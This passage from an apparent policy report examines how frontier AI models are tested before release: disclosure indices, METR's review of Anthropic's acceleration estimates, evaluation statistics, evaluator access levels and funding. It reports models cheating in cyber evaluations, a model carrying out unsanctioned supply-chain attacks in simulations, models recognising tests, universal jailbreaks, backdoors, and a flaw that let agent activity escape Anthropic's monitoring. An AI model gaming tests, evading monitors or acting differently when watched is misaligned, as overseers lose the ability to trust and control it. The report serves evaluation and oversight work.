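Those 30 missing summaries are one sign that disclosure is patchy, although some of the companies may still be within the transitional period for older models. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly. The average score in its December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people used their models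 after release. The fall in the average is partly due to the researchers changing some of the questions and adding new companies. The index covers transparency in general and does not directly measure how well companies document dangerous abilities.

An index of this kind shows whether a company has published something on a subject. Someone has to see the company's internal records to learn whether the published information is accurate.

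### METR's check of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has had such access at Anthropic. It accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had cited a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

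The next check, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, was much deeper. METR's staff studied test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of the training process and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They did not use the unreleased models. Anthropic also gave them the private version of its August report so they could compare it with the public version.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public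 report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The difference matters because a company's own thresholds determine when it has to take stronger measures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

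METR's own estimate for October is uncertain. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A combined score from many tests gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also thought, with less confidence, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

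METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers still cannot check much of the assessment, and METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

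Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but it does not justify the wording of the August report, because Anthropic could have told the public that the acceleration might already exceed two without revealing how it had achieved it.

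The terms of an outside review matter even when a company does not use all its rights under them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company vetoes publication, the public may never learn that a review took place.

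There are several ways to protect a company's secrets without letting the company make the final decision on what to redact. In March, METR (2026) judged the redactions in another Anthropic report by their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and their materiality. A regulator could apply the same criteria and make the final decision itself. The blogger thezvi suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see METR's full report. The European arrangement is more orderly because the AI Office receives the model report almost unredacted and must keep its secrets. The Code gives governments outside the EU no such right, so they would have to rely on the public summary or whatever the Office could share.

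## How a model is tested before release

Much of the evidence in a model report comes from evaluations, and governments have only recently begun to agree on how to run them. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its first guidance for third-party evaluators, the people or bodies outside the developer that test models. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

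The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST asked for comments on the draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Both guides cover only automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The Network's guidance excludes tests of safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies and studies of human users. It also excludes agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, although many of its practices apply to them too. Governments have therefore agreed mostly on the cheapest tests, but a release decision usually needs the others as well.

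### What each kind of test can show

A capability test measures what a model can do. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the non-profit SecureBio, describes tests of two versions of an OpenAI model, one close to the planned release and one without safeguards. The near-release version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before on three of its four knowledge benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The version without safeguards found a way past some of the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though SecureBio thought a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice. Such a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt might have brought the ability out. It also doesn't measure the other things an attacker would need, such as materials and laboratory skill.

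In a safeguard test, evaluators try to get past a model's protections. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding universal jailbreaks, which defeat safeguards across many types of harmful request, in every system it tested. But its experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in the newer of two models released six months apart. A safeguard test therefore measures how much effort it takes to get past the protections, and if the testers fail, someone with more time or a better idea may still succeed.

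Other tests examine a model's tendencies, or propensities, by checking whether it misbehaves when it could and nobody has asked it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Later that month AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, tampering with software other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These findings can both be true because results depend heavily on the scenario. A test of tendencies can compare two models in the same situation or reveal unexpected types of misconduct, but its failure rate does not predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

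A human uplift study measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers give one group the model and another group the tools people already have, such as an internet search, and compare how well they do. This kind of study comes closest to showing whether a model would make a novice more dangerous. But it is slow, because researchers have to recruit people and give them time to work, and by the end the developer may have a newer model. Researchers also cannot let volunteers make a real pathogen, so they use a harmless substitute task, and people may disagree about how well it represents the real one.

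### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards on any model that can carry out a cyberattack without human guidance. Before release, an evaluator has to find out whether a new model can do this.

The evaluator first records the decision the test should inform, in this case whether to add the safeguards. The Network puts this step first because it affects every later choice. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask which results would change the next step, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The test has no bearing on the decision if the developer would release the model with the same safeguards whatever the score.

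The evaluator then defines what the test will measure. "Hacking ability" is too vague, since a model can be good at finding flaws in software and much worse at using them. Anthropic found roughly this pattern in its Claude Opus 5 model in July 2026. A better definition would be the ability to take over a small company network without human help, starting with access to one computer. The evaluator should also write down what the test leaves out, such as networks with active defences. Some evaluators also set out a risk model, a theory of how the ability could lead to real harm. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that Network members discussed whether evaluations should use risk models and left the question open.

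Most evaluators will choose tasks from existing benchmarks. The Network advises them to inspect the questions by hand where they can, and to check whether the difficulty is right. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. It is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the training data, so that a model may reproduce a memorized solution instead of working it out. Comparing a model's score with human performance also helps, because whether a score of 10% is poor or alarming can depend on how hard the test is. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

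Next, the evaluator writes a protocol for the test, specifying the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring method. The Network wants every model scored the same way. Whether to use identical prompts is harder to decide. They make it easier to compare two models, but a prompt that suits one of them badly shows little about what that model could do. If another AI model grades the answers, people should also grade a sample to check its accuracy.

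The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. In its pre-release tests, AISI mainly reports pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, as it explained in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 30% of independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 97%

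The 97% matters to an attacker who can keep trying, while the 30% matters more to a company deciding whether to trust the same model with routine work.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

Before the final run, the evaluator tries to get the best performance out of the model. This is called elicitation, and it may involve giving the model clearer instructions, better tools or more time to reason, or using a version that does not refuse requests. Without elicitation, an evaluator can mistake a failure caused by a badly worded prompt for a lack of ability.

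But if the evaluator keeps changing the prompt until the model does well on particular questions, the score may not hold for others. The Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. With 100 tasks, the evaluator might use three to explore, 72 to tune the prompts and settings, and 25 for the final score, without looking at those 25 beforehand. These proportions are a rule of thumb. The Network describes tuning and scoring on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

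The computing power a model may use during the test can matter even more. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may read and write. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI varied this limit and estimated the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly two hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's main cyber suite were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert around 20 hours, no model succeeded until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

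Models run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, so a low limit hides the abilities that worry governments most. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computing, so a test with a fixed limit can understate progress between models. It recommends reporting how the score changes with the token budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. More computing does not always help, though. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

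### Running, checking and reporting

The evaluator does a small run to catch faults before running the full test. The Network advises keeping complete logs and recording the model's version, the settings and the evaluation code so that others can check the result.

Someone then has to read transcripts of what the model did. A failed attempt may only mean that the model refused, misread the instructions or gave the right answer in the wrong format. A successful attempt can also mislead, because the model may have found the answer online or in a solution file left in the test environment. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can use software to scan for such behaviour, but they need to check the software against human judgement.

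Some published test results also contain ordinary errors. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench almost three weeks after releasing the model, because it had configured the test wrongly. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes grading errors in a customer-service benchmark that made AI agents look overconfident. The answer key was wrong, so agents lost marks on tasks they had solved and were rightly sure about.

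The last step is a report that states how uncertain the result is. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions might have produced another score. For example, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83% for six successes in ten, and from about 11% to 60% for three. The attempts show that both models can carry out the attack, but these ranges overlap too much to tell which is better at it.

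An average also hides which failures occur. The Princeton researchers pointed out that an agent with a 70% success rate may fail at the same tasks every time or at different tasks on each run, and users can plan only for the consistent failures. A simple accuracy score also counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. The researchers recommended running tests repeatedly and reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average.

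Network members agree that reports should describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible about methods, but would withhold details such as dangerous biological data or working jailbreaks. In the cyber example, the evaluator could report the attack, the number of attempts and successes, the token limit and the absence of defenders, which would be far more useful to the developer than a label such as "high risk".

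### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose instead that the evaluator tests a safeguard 300 times and it never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the safeguard fails with probability p on each use, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05. When p is small, the solution is approximately

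p ≈ 3 / n

An evaluator who runs 300 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. For a model with a million comparable uses a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To be equally confident that the model fails no more than once a day, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

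Even this calculation is too optimistic, because 300 rewordings of one request are not 300 independent trials. A safeguard that recognises one of them will probably recognise the rest. Attackers also don't choose requests at random, but look for ones that work, then repeat and share them. In OpenAI's prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, a large improvement on its predecessor's 96.23%. That still leaves about one failure in 480 queries, and an attacker can automate thousands.

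### How governments test models now

In the United States, the government tests models under agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

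CAISI can test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. Its agreements with developers are meant to inform the government and encourage voluntary improvements, and NIST did not mention any power to delay a release.

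CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The public may hear about test results from the developer. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, for example, Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the model's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. To judge that description, a reader would need to know how many attacks the researchers tried and how long they spent on them.

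AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and publishes more of its results. During tests, it deliberately gives models access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters, as it explained in an *Incident Report* about a cyber test that went wrong in July 2026.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview before release, published in April, found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. AISI then received a newer version of the model, which became the first to complete both of its cyber ranges, simulated company networks where the attacker already has a foothold and nobody is defending. It succeeded six times on the first range, which has 32 steps, and in three of ten attempts on the second, which no model had solved before. AISI also ran its cyber range tests on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic published the findings with its own tests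 in July and concluded that Opus 5 had stronger cyber capabilities than Opus 4.8 but weaker ones than Mythos 5.

This testing depends on the developers' consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models, and its findings had led to changes in those models' defences. It could still test Mythos 5.1 later if it got access, but the safeguards would already be in use. Even when a developer cooperates, evaluators may have limited access.

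### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Evaluators often have too little time to find what they are looking for. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

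Some in the industry want reviews to stay short. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, has said they should take "a few days or a few weeks", and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has warned that government oversight could slow innovation. Twenty business days would just about fit within Krishna's range, and so would four days. But an evaluator who spends those four days getting the software to work may have no time left for elicitation, in which case a low score would reflect the deadline as much as the model's capabilities.

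A test becomes less informative once models score near its maximum. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a human expert about 12 hours, so the suite could not measure how far the model's ability extended beyond that. Safeguard tests can have the same problem, although their high scores look reassuring. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models did so well on them, but a near-perfect score on familiar attacks is a poor guide to performance against new ones. To reduce this problem, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

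Keeping the test questions secret also helps. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. However, secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to check the questions.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. The stronger results for Mythos Preview came from a later version of the same model, not from a new release. New tools, retraining and better prompts can add abilities after release, and when AISI set out its approach in 2024, it listed such changes as reasons to test again. A regulator that accepts one test at launch therefore needs a rule for when that result expires.

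A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and the Network warns that this can happen even if the model never mentions the test.

### What tests can still establish

Testing is still useful despite these weaknesses, because most of them make a model look less dangerous than it is. If a model completes an attack despite a short deadline, a poor prompt and a small token budget, its real ability is at least that great. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one, once evaluators have ruled out cheating and leaked answers. Even then, success on an undefended network does not prove that the model could defeat a well-defended one.

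Developers act on test results. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that further tests had convinced it that its model Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which under the company's framework required stronger safeguards during development and before release. A test that missed some of Astra's abilities could still have justified those safeguards, as long as it found enough to show that the model met the threshold.

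Negative results can also provide some evidence if many different tests agree. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results are very hard to generalize beyond the specific settings of the test. He nevertheless thought there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. OpenAI was more cautious about its own results, adding to Astra's system card six days after release that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

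Given this difference between positive and negative results, regulators can let evidence of a dangerous ability trigger stronger duties at once without treating a clean test as permission to remove safeguards. They can also ask for tests with larger computing budgets than most users can afford today. As computing gets cheaper, an ability that now appears only at 50 million tokens may become affordable to many more people while the same model is still in use.

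## How much access outside evaluators need

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model's public version learns how that version responds. To find out what the model could do without its safeguards, or whether the developer tested it properly, the evaluator needs more help from the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that help into access to the model, information about it, and time.

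### Access to the model

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot see how it works inside. If the developer grants this access before release, the evaluator can check whether the planned product gives dangerous help while there is still time to change it.

Black-box access can include versions of a model that the public never sees, such as a "helpful-only" version without refusal training, which lets evaluators test the model's underlying ability. If evaluators can also switch off the filters around the model, they can compare results with and without the filters to see how much protection the filters give.

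Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This raw reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it declined the request. It may also show that the model has recognised the test. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reports that participants at an event in May 2026 thought evaluators might need both the raw reasoning and the model's internal representations to deal with models recognising tests.

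Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts may never do so during an ordinary test, but an evaluator who can read the probabilities may be able to estimate the rate directly. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data the evaluator chooses. This shows what the model might do after someone retrains it, which matters most when customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights.

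White-box access adds the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. Evaluators can use these to look for hidden abilities or for backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Evaluators who hold the weights can do all this independently, but those without them can still do much of it through an interface to the developer's servers. In experiments on open-weight models, white-box methods uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting alone had missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model, so it was unclear how much they would add there.

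### Documents, staff and time

Some questions are hard to settle by testing the model. A breakdown of the training data suggests which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, may explain why the model refuses a request. Full reports of the company's own tests let an outsider judge whether its conclusions follow from the results, and staff can explain what the reports leave out. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In another case, OpenAI only confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

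The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer evaluation may delay the model's release. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time and release a version the evaluators did not test.

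More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Access to token probabilities saves time because evaluators need fewer samples to get precise results. But an evaluator with four days cannot make much use of a large archive of internal reports, and even the complete training data would be a poor substitute for white-box access when searching for backdoors.

### One biological test with three kinds of access

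Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can help with a dangerous biological task. The evaluator has 100 questions that experts consider important to the task, and at first can use only the public version. The model refuses 90 questions and answers four of the others correctly. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

When the public version of a model refuses an evaluator's questions, the evaluator can conclude that it gave little help with those questions, asked in that way, but not that the model lacks the knowledge, because the refusals could be hiding it. Limits on how often a customer can query the model may also leave too few attempts for a reliable result, and the finding comes too late to affect the release.

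The developer now provides a version without safeguards, and the model answers 60 questions correctly. The evaluator can conclude that the model has much of the relevant knowledge and that the safeguards were keeping that knowledge from the public. The release decision therefore depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat and how well the developer protects the weights. If the model had answered only six correctly, and its reasoning showed that it was trying to answer correctly, the evaluator could report finding little ability with the prompts used. That result would be much stronger evidence of safety than the result of the first test, although a better prompt might still raise the score.

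Next, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on related material, keeping the test questions out of the training data, and the score rises to 80. This score estimates what someone who could retrain the model might get from it. The original model may not have had all this ability, because the extra training may have taught it some of the answers. The evaluator could check by giving an older, public model the same training. If the older model also reached 80, the new one would add little danger as measured by this test. If the new model's score had stayed at six, the evaluator could report that retraining with this data and this amount of computing had not produced the ability, though someone with better data might still succeed.

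None of these results shows that a novice could carry out the task in a laboratory. The evaluator would need a human uplift study for that.

### The Access Levels and the EU Code

The Code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice. It allows for three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level (AL) for each.

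| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including versions without safeguards and raw reasoning | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, how well the safeguards perform | Also details of the company's test methods and the model's tools and settings | Also a detailed breakdown of the data and full internal test reports |
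| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a significant jump in ability | Models with a very large jump, or releases that depend on the results |

The paper considers AL1 the minimum under the Code, partly by inference. For monitoring after release, the Code explicitly gives outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the models' reasoning. The paper argues that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. This is sensible, but it is the paper's interpretation and not the Commission's. The paper acknowledges that the Code can be interpreted in other ways, and that following best practice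 may not be enough to comply with it.

The labels AL1 to AL3 do not yet have standard definitions. RUSI's taskforce on secure access adopted the labels but put raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. "AL1 access" in a test report could therefore mean two different things, so evaluators should list what they received.

### What evaluators received

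In January 2026, many outside evaluations fell short of even AL1. Evaluators often had only black-box access, received information they could not verify, and worked for days instead of weeks. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week. No developer appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days or disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

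Government institutes sometimes got more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards, with details of how they worked and where they were weak. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) came to a similar conclusion, describing access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited".

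Access has since improved. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read the models' reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies control AI agents. Developers still decide who gets access. Anthropic, for example, declined to give Britain's institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What could leak

More access reduces false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability. With more time and context, evaluators are also less likely to overstate a danger. But more access also increases the risk of leaks and misuse. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. An evaluator's notes on how to get past a filter would help an attacker, and a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers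 may unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

RUSI's taskforce has mapped these risks in the most detail. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, including some from AI companies. It rates how much each type of access contributes to dangers such as model theft, jailbreaks and stolen passwords. Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone can train a copy on the model's answers. The paper rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, since an attacker could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the test ends make all the other risks worse.

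The taskforce considered only closed models, and only tests by private evaluators and independent researchers. It did not study access for government regulators, so it is uncertain how well its ratings apply to a national AI institute. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much outsiders may see. The ratings are expert judgements, some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples do not involve third-party evaluation. One of the closest examples, the 2023 LLaMA leak, involved researchers who had received the model's weights, which most evaluators do not need.

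Charnock and colleagues think AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks and is feasible for developers today. But Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning in their riskiest category, changes to the model's internals. Much of this disagreement would disappear if evaluators fine-tuned a separate copy on the developer's servers, because their changes would not affect the version customers use.

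### How to reduce the risk

With remote access, the weights can stay on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends requests through an interface, and the servers run the tests and return only the agreed results. Developers can limit each account to what the test requires and set it to expire automatically. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of computer hardware, could allow deeper tests without exposing the data inside, but they are not yet efficient enough for very large computations.

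For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in a secure room at the company. European Central Bank inspectors work in a similar way, using lockable offices and read-only access to a bank's systems. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. Staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Working on site avoids sending passwords and sensitive data over the internet, but visitors may overhear things unrelated to the test.

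Developers can also vet evaluators and require them to wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk to a company's secrets than its own employees, who may be free to go straight to a rival.

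These measures take up staff time, and some can weaken the test. RUSI's taskforce recommends that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their queries. This helps detect theft, but it also shows the developer the test questions, which evaluators may want to keep secret so they can reuse them. A separate security team could hold the logs and keep them from the staff who train the models.

Developers can also give evaluators different levels of access. Anthropic is creating three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, which is for narrow reviews, while METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest.

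### Evaluators inside the company

Tests of a model reveal little about how a company supervises the AI agents it uses internally. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The employee found flaws, including one where changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

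Working on site does not guarantee enough access. When METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The newest arrangements give evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-member team has company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, so outside white-box work on closed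 models may be starting. OpenAI provides the access it thinks each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi criticised this as less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Proposals differ on whether evaluators should have to justify requests for more access or developers should have to justify refusing them. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to ask only for what their specific test requires. Charnock and colleagues would give embedded evaluators any further information they ask for, unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. The narrower rule suits a defined test such as the biological one, where the evaluator knows beforehand which versions of the model to request. It works badly when evaluators are looking for unknown weaknesses in a company's systems, because they cannot list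 in advance the documents that would reveal those weaknesses.

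## Who the evaluators are and who pays them

A developer that decides how much an evaluator may see usually also chooses the evaluator. An evaluator that depends on the developer for future contracts, or even just for access to unreleased models, has a reason to please it. The strength of that reason depends on where the evaluator's money and access come from.

There are few evaluators to choose from. In September 2023, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed only six outside groups that tested frontier models for large-scale risks, though it did not claim the list was complete. Three years later, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field had a few dozen organisations worldwide.

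### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the national AI institutes, so no developer can threaten their income. Governments can also give their testers classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, which private groups rarely see. Some institutes are well funded by the standards of the field. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI.

However, most institutes have little legal power over developers. AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers but few staff to test models. Institutes also answer to politicians, who may want to attract AI companies or stay ahead of a rival country. A foreign government might therefore distrust an institute's findings even if no company paid for them.

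### Non-profits and companies

METR is the best-known non-profit evaluator. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022 as part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR depends mostly on donations, and the donors it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office, so two government bodies that might otherwise check its findings, AISI and the AI Office, pay it.

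METR takes no money from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from people who work at frontier developers. Its founder was earlier open to such donations, in the undated post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, as long as they came from people outside senior management and made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR has grown quickly. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for a joint project on testing models before release, according to RAND (2024). METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and roughly $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. Still, money is probably no longer METR's main problem. Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, and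 its website lists only 25 technical staff. AI companies recruit the same people and pay them extremely well.

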